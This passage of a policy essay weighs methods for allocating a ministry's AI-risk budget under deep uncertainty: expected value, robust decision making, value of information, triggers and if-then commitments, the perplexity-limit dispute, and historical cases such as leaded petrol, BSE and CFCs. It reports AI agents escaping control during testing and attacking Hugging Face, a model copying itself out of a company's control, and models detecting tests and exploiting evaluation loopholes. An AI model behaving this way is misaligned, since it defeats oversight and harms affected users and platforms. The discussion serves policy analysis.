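Where the ministry spends the money therefore depends on whether it listens to the expert who says 10%. An official who excludes that estimate as implausible has made a judgement about probability and should say so. The conditions found by scenario discovery are more reliable than the counts because, with the other assumptions unchanged, the two programmes tie at a *p* of 1% however many futures the analyst runs above or below that point.

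### Use on AI so far

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where its researchers use RDM. Applications to AI are mostly proposals. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. One neglected case is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

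Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to such scenarios. They could then find gaps in each other's plans without agreeing on how likely the scenarios are. The proposal borrows RDM's reasoning, but Mengesha did not test any policies in a model. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, also describes a lack of such modeling. Its author had seen many AI scenarios and probability forecasts, but no computer model that tested AI policies on thousands of futures.

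The nearest thing to one is a simulation of AI policies in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026). It covers three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures against each one, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined in over two billion ways.

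To test a package of measures, the researchers had a language model rewrite three short stories about the harm, set about five years in the future, as if the measures were in force. A language model then scored how severe the harm was in each story and how many people it affected. The researchers had adjusted these scores to resemble the public's ratings. They searched for packages that scored well on harm reduction, cost and public support using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best packages found so far. The table shows average results for the three harms under some of the weightings the researchers tried.

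| What the search aimed for | Measures in the package | Fall in severity, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction, low cost and public support equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Mostly harm reduction | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm reduction and low cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm reduction alone | 11 | 1.76 |

Three measures achieved about 95% as much as 11 measures did. Perhaps a few well-chosen measures provide most of the benefit, or perhaps the language model gives a lower score to almost any story in which someone has dealt with the problem. Barnett and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right, because they measured perceived rather than actual harm. They also assigned the cost ratings themselves. They call their work a proof of concept and recommend it to policymakers only as a starting point.

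Unlike RDM, the study by Barnett and colleagues tested every package on the same three stories for each harm, though it varied how much weight to give each goal. A requirement that technology companies be transparent about how they collect and use data appeared in 69% of the final packages against political manipulation. That suggests the requirement would suit policymakers with different priorities, but not that it would work in many futures. The study also leaves out catastrophes, so a ministry cannot use it to choose between demonstrated and speculative harms.

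### The missing causal model

RAND could test the water plan because people broadly know how a water system works. Less rain means less groundwater, and engineers can measure how much less. Even if the model was wrong about the future climate, it could still be right about how a given climate would affect the region's supply. Nobody has a comparable model of how spending on AI safety changes the chance of a disaster. Running the ministry's guess of one tenth through 10,000 futures would not make it more accurate. In the simulation study, each measure had whatever effect the language model wrote into the story.

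Kolt and colleagues describe features of AI that make such a model hard to build. One is feedback, where a system changes what it is predicting, as when algorithms that predict house prices influence the prices they later learn from. Another is that many products depend on the same underlying model, so their failures can be connected. If ten hospitals each used an independent system with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, it would be practically impossible for all ten to fail on the same day. If all ten relied on one model with a 1% chance of failing, they would all fail together about once every 100 days. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would miss this danger in every future they considered.

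RDM can handle some disagreement about causes because analysts can test the same policy in several competing models. For loss of control, one model might assume that AI systems become dangerous gradually, giving engineers time to correct them, and another that dangerous abilities appear suddenly. A policy that does acceptably in both models would have a stronger case for funding than one that does so in only one. But this works only if at least one of the models is roughly right, which there is currently no way to check.

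AI-assisted fraud is much easier to model, because banks and police already record some of the attempts, losses and refunds. The ministry could start there, then look for measures that pay for themselves by reducing fraud alone but might also help against a disaster. Stricter identity checks by cloud companies might be one, since they could hinder both criminals who rent computers for scams and an AI system trying to copy itself to new servers. If the savings on fraud covered the cost of the checks, the ministry could adopt them whatever it believed about *p*.

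## Acting in stages, with research, triggers and reversible steps

The ministry has so far tried to settle five years of spending in a single decision. It could instead commit part of the money, pay for research, and decide how to spend the rest once it knows more. This helps only if the research might change the later decision and is finished before most of the harm occurs.

### What it is worth to know *p*

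The value of information is the improvement officials can expect in a decision if they learn something before making it. Take the weights of 90% on a *p* of 0.1% and 10% on a *p* of 10%. Without further information, the ministry would choose the catastrophe programme, with an expected benefit of €2.18bn. If it could learn the true value of *p* first, it would have a 90% chance of choosing the fraud programme, worth €2bn, and a 10% chance of choosing the catastrophe programme, then worth €20bn:

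0.9 × €2bn + 0.1 × €20bn = €3.8bn

Knowing *p* is therefore worth €1.62bn, more than three times the ministry's budget. All of this gain comes from the more likely case, in which the ministry learns that the disaster is very improbable and moves its money to tackling fraud. So research on catastrophic risk can be worth its cost even if its only benefit is to fraud victims.

Real research is less reliable. Suppose a study identifies the true value of *p* 80% of the time. It would have a 26% chance of reporting the higher figure, and most such reports would be wrong because the lower figure is much more likely to begin with. After a report of the higher figure, the ministry should give that figure a probability of about 31%, which makes the catastrophe programme worth €6.3bn. If the study reports the lower figure, the ministry should fund the fraud programme. The expected benefit with the study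 is €3.12bn, so the study is still worth €0.94bn.

Information that cannot change the choice is worth nothing to the ministry. If the experts disagreed only about whether *p* was 2% or 10%, the catastrophe programme would be the better choice either way. Officials should therefore ask what researchers could find that would move the estimate of *p* across 1%. The prospects of such a finding are modest. The forecasters described earlier expected even their best questions to narrow the gap between the worried and sceptical groups by only about one percentage point by 2030. The €1.62bn is the most an answer could be worth, and a research grant may not produce an answer.

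If the ministry funds nothing while it waits for the answer, and the harm is spread evenly over the five years, each year of waiting loses a fifth of the benefit. Leaving aside the unspent money, an informed choice after *t* years is worth €3.8bn × (1 − *t*/5). That exceeds €2.18bn only if the answer comes within about 2.1 years.

### Keeping options open

The ministry can act while it waits. Suppose it will learn *p* after two years, spends €0.1bn a year and can move money freely between the programmes.

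| What the ministry funds for the first two years | Expected benefit over five years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €2.28bn |
| All on fraud | €3.08bn |
| Half on each | €3.12bn |
| All on catastrophe | €3.15bn |

A ministry that signed a five-year contract for the catastrophe programme would expect only €2.18bn. A clause letting it leave after two years would be worth up to €0.97bn. This is option value, the extra value of being able to change a decision later. The last three rows differ by only €0.07bn, so being able to revise the decision matters far more here than the starting point, which was hard to choose with earlier methods.

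Money is harder to move in practice than in the table. A ministry that spent everything on fraud for two years might have nobody able to run the catastrophe programme once the answer was known. That is a reason to keep a small team working on a harm while it ranks second.

Some choices permanently remove later options. A developer that holds back a model's weights can still publish them next month, but once anyone can download them, it cannot recall the copies. A plan to respond in year three to loss of control over AI is useless if the disaster happens in year two. While officials are still learning, they have reason to give up more than they otherwise would to avoid irreversible outcomes.

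Regulation can be hard to reverse too. A licensing system creates an agency with permanent staff, and firms that have paid for licences may want to keep competitors out. If the danger proves minor, society may go on paying for protection it doesn't need. This is another reason to prefer a temporary pause to a permanent ban.

Governments differ in how much room they leave for revision. Kolt and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act is hard to amend, but officials can change some key provisions through secondary legislation, technical standards and a code of practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary framework on AI risk a "living document". President Biden's executive order on AI was easier to undo, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies have little reason to invest in complying with rules that can be revoked so easily.

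None of these frameworks specifies what information would lead officials to change it. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding an application to its list of high-risk systems. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to foresee every contingency work badly in complex systems. But officials must then argue about what counts as enough evidence each time they consider a change, often when a company already has money at stake.

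### Signposts, triggers and review dates

In adaptive planning, officials have that argument earlier. They choose which measurements to follow, called signposts, and set a trigger for each, which is the result at which they will act. They prepare the response in advance, including the money, staff and legal powers it needs. They also set a date for reviewing the plan, whether or not a trigger has been reached by then. The Californian water agency described earlier used a simple version when it planned to compare supply with demand every five years.

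For the ministry, with invented figures, a plan might look like this:

| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to AI-assisted fraud, reported by banks | More than €5bn in a year | Banks hold large payments to new recipients for a day |
| Independent tests of self-copying | A publicly available model rents a server and copies itself there without help | Cloud companies check customers' identities, and €0.1bn moves to the catastrophe programme |
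| Incidents reported by developers | A developer needs more than a day to stop an AI agent | Government specialists inspect the developer and can suspend similar tests |

Fraud costs the country €4bn a year in this example, so the first trigger leaves some room for ordinary variation. The second trigger would come too late if parliament still had to debate identity checks, so parliament would need to pass that law beforehand, with a clause that stops it taking effect until the test result arrives.

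The response must also work at the scale of the problem. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool, where regulators may have to intervene at a very large number of firms before the damage is complete. Human inspectors could not check every firm, so some automated oversight may be necessary despite its own risks.

### Four responses for different kinds of risk

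Officials also have to decide what kind of response each harm needs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, offers one scheme, which sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. A risk is more urgent if the harm already happens often, spreads quickly or leaves little time to intervene. Its consequences depend on how many people it could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

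| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Rapid response | Shared warnings, help for victims |
| Lower, because effects build up slowly | Widespread | Long-term monitoring | Tracking effects by age and occupation, adjusting training |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, delayed release, ways to shut a system down |
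| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Routine management | Quality checks, user feedback |

Fraud belongs in the first row. Loss of control has not happened, but it belongs in the third because there might be very little time to stop it. Employment shows why policymakers need patience with harms in the second row. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. It could not separate AI's effect from other causes.

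The scheme is useful because a ministry can apply it without agreeing on *p*. But because the scheme leaves out *p*, a ministry cannot use it to divide the €0.5bn. A disaster with a 0.1% probability gets the same priority as one with a 10% probability, and the scheme also leaves out what each response costs or achieves. It sets no numerical thresholds either, so two officials could put the same risk in different rows.

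Qiao and colleagues expect risks to move between rows and call for regular review. A capability that researchers have seen only in tests may appear in ordinary use, or better safeguards may return a risk to routine management. They suggest that a cluster of similar incidents should prompt officials to reassess a routinely managed risk, but they do not say how many incidents make a cluster, so a government that adopted the scheme would have to add the triggers itself.

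### If-then commitments

AI developers have written their own triggers, often called if-then commitments. The company commits to adding certain safeguards or holding a model back if the model shows a specified dangerous capability. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers jointly promised to set such thresholds. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such arrangements were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

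The wording of the "if" can determine whether safeguards are required. Companies added the biological safeguards described earlier because their tests could not rule out the danger. If they had promised to act only once tests confirmed the danger, they could have released the same models without the extra protection. The difference grows as tests become less reliable, because a trigger that requires confirmation goes off less often, while one that applies unless the danger is ruled out goes off more often.

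A voluntary commitment also leaves the company to set the threshold, run the test, interpret the result and bear the cost of responding. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that legislation govern part of this process. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the proposed principles, which include required risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators who work inside companies with an employee's access, and a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

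### Laws that mainly produce evidence

Legislatures have so far concentrated on making companies disclose what they know. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

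| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the code of practice appeared in July 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration open since 10 November; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 |

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act requires developers of "frontier models" to publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500m must also register and publish a safety framework. Fines reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and in November the state's attorney general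 set up a unit to enforce the law. The incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so officials will see them but outside researchers may not.

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model that reached the same abilities below that threshold, for example through a better training method, would fall outside the definition.

Its definition of an incident may also be too narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. They gained access to five customer datasets but injured nobody, so a similar attack would have to qualify under some other part of the law. Such an attack could also end before a 72-hour reporting deadline, so these reports are more useful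 for preventing later incidents than for stopping the current one.

Voluntary disclosure may have been a poor guide to how often such incidents happened. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under state unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are right, the company disclosed only about a third of the incidents.

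Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell proposed 15 goals for laws that produce evidence. None of these goals requires officials to decide first which AI risks are real.

| Type of goal | Goals |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government AI institute |
| Information companies must record or report | Registration of models; basic facts about each one; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
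| Scrutiny of those records | Publication in redacted form, with full access for authorities; comparison with competitors' records in court |
| Other duties | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

By their count, the EU fully met nine of these goals in February 2025. Britain and the United States each met one, by having an AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare companies' records. Some of the American state laws have since added registration and incident reporting.

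Proponents' best argument for compulsory records is that they would change developers' incentives. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a document showing that an engineer knew of a fault can lose the company a case. A company is therefore legally safer if it investigates less. If every developer has to keep the same records, and a court can compare them, the developer with the thinnest file looks negligent.

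One objection is that such records could lead to stricter rules later. The three researchers reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. They also defend thresholds based on computing power as a stopgap until agencies can evaluate models themselves, though these can miss efficiently trained models.

### How triggers fail

A trigger is useful only if the measurement behind it is reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A plan should include a response for when a test stops being informative. For example, once evaluators report that a model can usually tell a test from real use, officials could stop accepting a pass as a reason to relax safeguards.

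Incident counts have a different weakness. The OECD's monitor of media reports recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Stanford's AI Index has only 362 incidents for 2025. Qiao and colleagues caution that changes in press coverage and collection methods affect the OECD's totals, so a trigger set at 5,000 records might go off because journalists had become more interested in AI. Officials in most countries have no dependable reports of their own to use instead. Of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

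Sometimes the company has the measurement and outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reviewed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that removal, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

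Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some possible signposts: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. These figures measure the danger more directly than a count of news stories does, but without agreed triggers the company could publish worrying numbers every quarter and continue as before.

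A clear warning can also fail to prompt action. California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said afterwards that it was isolating its tests more strictly and adding monitoring. When incidents come one at a time, engineers can treat each as a separate fault to repair. A rule to suspend a type of test after ten losses of control would force a decision about the incidents as a group.

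Responding is also most expensive when a trigger goes off, because a company may have a valuable product ready and a competitor close behind. One remedy is to make the response automatic, so that an official or executive who wants to cancel it has to do so publicly and give reasons. This suits quickly reversible responses, such as suspending a test, but it would have been a poor arrangement for a false alarm that closed hospitals.

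### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a new kind of trigger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words, in which the model gave probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ to the words that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *q*ₙ) / *N*)

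If the model gives every correct word a 25% chance, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss.

Pachocki suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone. This is an if-then commitment with a stated condition for lifting the limits, which many proposals for a pause lack.

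The data OpenAI released with the proposal show why a signpost like this could be valuable. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The decline became about seven times faster, though this estimate rests on only 13 models. If developers had set a limit 0.1 below the current level, they would have had four and a half years to prepare for it at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one. The trend changed in February, but the public did not learn of it until November.

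Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but called loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for results such as solving a problem or writing working code.

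The second stage can make a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Any limit on loss that allowed GPT-4o would have allowed o3 too. A limit would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and to spend the pause finding better training methods. Capabilities could then jump as soon as developers lifted it.

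Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose 1% of words contain a Z and the model gives each of them a one-in-a-billion chance, while predicting everything else as well as before. Its perplexity would rise from 4 to about 4.9, so it would meet a minimum of 4.5 with its useful abilities almost intact. An auditor could catch this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

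Pachocki had already acknowledged several difficulties. Companies' figures are hard to compare, and OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which would favour a model trained on similar code over an equally capable competitor. Perplexity does not show which dangerous tasks a model can do, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be better than none, though worse than other ways to slow development, and could accept it as part of a larger scheme.

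The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki's proposal already included "other measurements". Deciding how to combine the measurements is harder. Suppose a regulator tracks three measures, such as perplexity, the scale of reinforcement learning and AI's share of research work. Suppose also that each detects 60% of dangerous advances and gives a false alarm in 5% of years, and that their errors are independent.

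| When the regulator acts | Dangerous advances detected | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen measure crosses its limit | 60% | 5% |
| Any of the three does | 94% | 14% |
| At least two do | 65% | 0.7% |

A regulator could order extra testing when any one measure crosses its limit, because a false alarm would waste little. It could require two measures to cross their limits before halting a training run. A company could still hide an advance on one measure, but it would have to hide it on all three to avoid the extra tests. The real improvement would be smaller than the table shows, because a single new training method could go undetected by several measures at once.

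## Testing the methods on warnings that were dismissed and proved right

Old warnings offer a way to test these methods because their outcomes are now known and written records show what officials knew at the time. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected 14 cases, in which specialists dated the first warnings about hazards such as asbestos and X-rays and traced what governments did next. A second volume (2013) added more cases, including leaded petrol.

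Governments responded very differently to leaded petrol, mad cow disease and the gases that damage the ozone layer. A fair test applies each method only to the evidence that existed when officials had to decide.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from "knocking", a fault that had prevented carmakers from building more efficient ones. In October 1922, about four months before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985).

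One official at the US Public Health Service proposed experiments. The head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and said ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The Surgeon General, who led the service, asked the industry instead. Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably be almost free of lead.

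In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died and 35 others became severely ill. New York City and many other places banned leaded gasoline. The following May, the Surgeon General called companies, doctors and trade unions to a one-day conference, which the US Public Health Service recorded in *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). The service could do little more, because no federal law allowed it to restrict the fuel even if the fuel proved harmful.

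Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, used measurements of carbon monoxide in New York to estimate how much lead the public would inhale. Cars burning leaded petrol would emit about 1.4 milligrams of lead with every litre of carbon monoxide. Street air contained about one part carbon monoxide in 10,000, so a person breathing 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours would inhale roughly half a milligram of lead. Henderson cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. The calculation assumed that no lead stayed in the exhaust system.

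Some evidence suggested that the fuel was safe. Cincinnati's health department had visited every filling station in the city and found no illness that workers blamed on the fuel. A Navy officer had spent a ten-hour flight leaning into the exhaust of an engine burning it and felt no ill effects. Frank Howard, speaking for the company that sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50% further. He said that the company could not "act on a remote probability" and that only proof should stop the development.

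The lack of reported cases was weak evidence of safety. Henderson thought that 999 in 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. If doctors caught only one case in 1,000, a city with 500 mildly poisoned residents would still have a 61% chance of no recognised cases.

Delegates dropped a clause calling for sales of leaded petrol to stop while a committee investigated, and instead praised the company for having already suspended sales voluntarily. The committee then examined 252 men in seven months, including 77 who had driven cars on leaded petrol, and found "no good grounds" for prohibiting it. If one in 200 such drivers had developed a disease by then, there was a 68% chance that none of the 77 would have it. But the same rate among the 767,000 drivers and garage and filling-station workers whom one delegate counted would mean about 3,800 sick people.

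The committee knew its study was limited, warned that wider use might cause slow, less obvious disease, and urged Congress to pay for more research. According to Rosner and Markowitz, the government never did this research, and scientists working for the additive's manufacturer did the later studies. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. One estimate is that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to leaded petrol, or about 2.6 each.

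Horizon scanning would have added little in 1922, because Clark had already spotted the danger. The service needed money and a duty to follow up his warning.

By 1925, expected value would probably have favoured a temporary halt. Suppose that stopping sales for a year would lose $80m of fuel savings, while selling a dangerous fuel nationwide would do $2bn of harm. The halt is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 4%. A permanent ban that lost $1bn of savings would need a probability above 50%, which was much harder to defend on that evidence. The case for a halt also depends on whether the study done in the meantime could detect the danger, and a study of 252 men had little chance of doing so.

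Strong precaution, the rule Henderson wanted, would have kept the fuel off the market until its makers proved it safe. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons at Harvard, knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, so in her view the rule would have amounted to a ban. A milder version, like the European Commission's, would have allowed a temporary restriction and made somebody responsible for the missing research.

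An analyst using RDM would have looked for a policy that worked whether or not street lead was dangerous, and the obvious candidate was a substitute for lead. The president of the company selling the additive told the conference that alcohols and some other fuels also prevented knocking, though the main type of petrol did not. Hamilton pointed out that Britain had replaced a poisonous solvent in aircraft varnish after 12 deaths, during a war. RDM could not have shown whether a substitute would be cheap enough, but it would have given officials a reason to find out before the whole country depended on lead.

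The methods therefore point towards limited sales, a search for substitutes and a longer study at public expense. They could not have revealed how much harm was coming. The damage that later mattered most was to children's developing brains, a different harm from the poisoning Henderson had calculated.

### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British vets identified it in 1986, and investigators traced it to feed containing the remains of other animals. In July 1988 the government banned feeding ruminants, such as cattle and sheep, with protein from other ruminants. It had also asked a working party led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood whether people could catch the disease.

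The working party's report appeared on 27 February 1989. That day, a junior agriculture minister summarised its conclusion in a written parliamentary answer, printed in Hansard, saying that the risk to people appeared remote and BSE was therefore "most unlikely" to affect human health. The main reason was that British sheep had carried scrapie, a related disease, for over 200 years with no evidence that people caught it.

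The working party added that the consequences would be serious if its judgement was wrong. But the answer gave no figure for either the risk or the possible damage, so different readers could take "remote" to mean one in a hundred or one in a million. The wording also became more confident, from "appears remote" in the summary to "very remote" when the minister gave the government's response a few paragraphs later.

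The government still took precautions. It slaughtered cattle suspected of having BSE and kept their meat and milk out of the food supply. It planned to outlaw baby food containing certain cattle organs, spent almost £1m on research in a year, and arranged to monitor changes in Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal human brain disease. The main gap was that adults could still eat the brains of infected cattle that looked healthy. In November 1989 the government banned brain, spinal cord and several other organs from all human food.

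In March 1996 the British government announced that scientists had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD). The most likely explanation was that the patients had eaten infected beef products before the 1989 ban. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. Other countries stopped buying British beef, and the government had millions of cattle destroyed.

A break-even calculation in February 1989 would have shown that a "remote" risk could still justify a ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that banning these organs from all food would cost £20m, and that without the ban there was a 0.5% chance that 10,000 people would die. The ban would prevent 50 expected deaths at £400,000 each, a reasonable price even though the danger would probably turn out not to exist.

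Officials using RDM could have tested the ban without the 0.5%, under one causal model in which BSE behaves like scrapie and cannot infect people, and another in which passing through cattle has changed what the disease can infect. The ban wastes a modest amount of money under the first model and saves lives under the second, so the scientists would not have had to agree on which was right.

Precaution leads to the same answer. Researchers had already infected mice with BSE, so the danger had the laboratory support that the anti-paranoia test requires. The planned rule for baby food is also hard to reconcile with the lack of a rule for adult food. Infants may be more vulnerable, but nobody had evidence that adults were safe.

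The CJD monitoring was a signpost of the kind used in adaptive planning, and it detected the new disease. It could not protect the first victims because the disease takes years to develop. By the time doctors saw a change, people had been eating infected meat for a decade. For a harm with a long delay, officials need a trigger much earlier in the chain of events, such as the discovery of infected tissue in food or in an animal species not previously known to be affected.

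Nobody knows how many of the victims became infected during the nine-month delay between the Southwood report and the wider ban. Some probably caught the disease before anyone had identified it in cattle, when no method of ranking known risks could have helped them.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that, because CFCs are so stable, they would drift upwards unchanged until strong sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine. They warned that each chlorine atom could then destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

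The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps at around the same time. Manufacturers had called the idea that CFCs destroy ozone an unproved hypothesis, but by then laboratory work and measurements in the upper atmosphere supported parts of it.

The predicted ozone loss also kept changing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate was 2% to 4%. Policymakers ranking harms by expected value would have moved CFCs up and down their list as scientists' understanding of the chemistry changed.

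The case for the spray-can ban depended much less on the estimated ozone loss, because people could switch to pumps, roll-ons or other propellants at little cost. If the ban was worth 50 times its cost at a 16% loss, it would still be worth about nine times its cost at 3%, assuming the benefit is proportional to the loss. Governments left alone refrigerators and foam, for which substitutes were harder to find. That fits both expected value and the rule that costlier measures need stronger proof.

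An RDM analysis would have supported the ban for the same reason, but would also have shown that it was not enough in futures where refrigeration and foam kept growing. Total emissions would then recover even if every spray can switched propellants. Production did grow again in the 1980s. A plan with a trigger based on total production would have prompted a response without waiting for damage.

In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The theory that chlorine destroys ozone was correct, but no model had predicted a hole over Antarctica because the models left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in the polar winter. Scenario planners could have asked what would happen if ozone fell much faster than expected, but they could hardly have predicted that it would happen over Antarctica.

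Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They acted after the discovery of the ozone hole but before scientists had firmly established its cause. Aircraft measurements linking the hole to chlorine became public two weeks later. The agreement also required regular scientific reviews, which governments later used to bring in a full phase-out, by 1996 in richer countries.

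CFCs are the best of the three cases for acting before proof, but action still came too late to prevent all the damage. The European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the next 50 years, as children grew up under a thinner ozone layer. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so much of the harm would still have happened even with an immediate ban in 1985.

Governments moved faster on CFCs than on lead, even though the evidence of harm from lead was stronger. In 1925 everyone at the conference knew that lead was poisonous, and workers had already died making the additive. In 1978 the harm from CFCs was entirely speculative. A more plausible explanation is that giving up CFC spray cans cost consumers and most companies very little, while the car and oil industries were basing their future plans on leaded petrol.

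### Knowledge that officials had and did not use

Some of these failures came from real ignorance, which a better method might have allowed for but could not have removed. Others happened even though someone in or near the government already had the necessary information. In the extreme case of asbestos, the European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type in use until 1999.

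| Hazard | What officials could have used | What they could not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | The committee's warning that a short study could miss slow disease | How small a dose would harm children |
| BSE | The working party's warning that an error would be serious | Whether people could catch the disease |
| CFCs | Figures showing that uses other than spray cans were growing | That a hole would open over Antarctica |
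| Asbestos | Reports that the dust injured workers' lungs | In 1898, that it also caused a cancer decades later |

More advanced analysis would have done little about the middle column. In 1924 the makers of tetraethyl lead obtained a contract that required the US Bureau of Mines to get their approval before publishing its research on the fuel's safety. The Bureau's study then cleared the fuel. Officials who used that study in an expected-value calculation, or in a model of a thousand possible futures, would have been falsely reassured.

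The response to BSE failed partly because the 1988 feed ban was poorly enforced. Feed mills went on contaminating cattle feed with material that was still legal for pigs and poultry, and more than 40,000 cattle born after the ban caught the disease. An RDM analysis could usefully have included a future in which contamination continued despite the ban, but somebody would still have had to inspect the mills.

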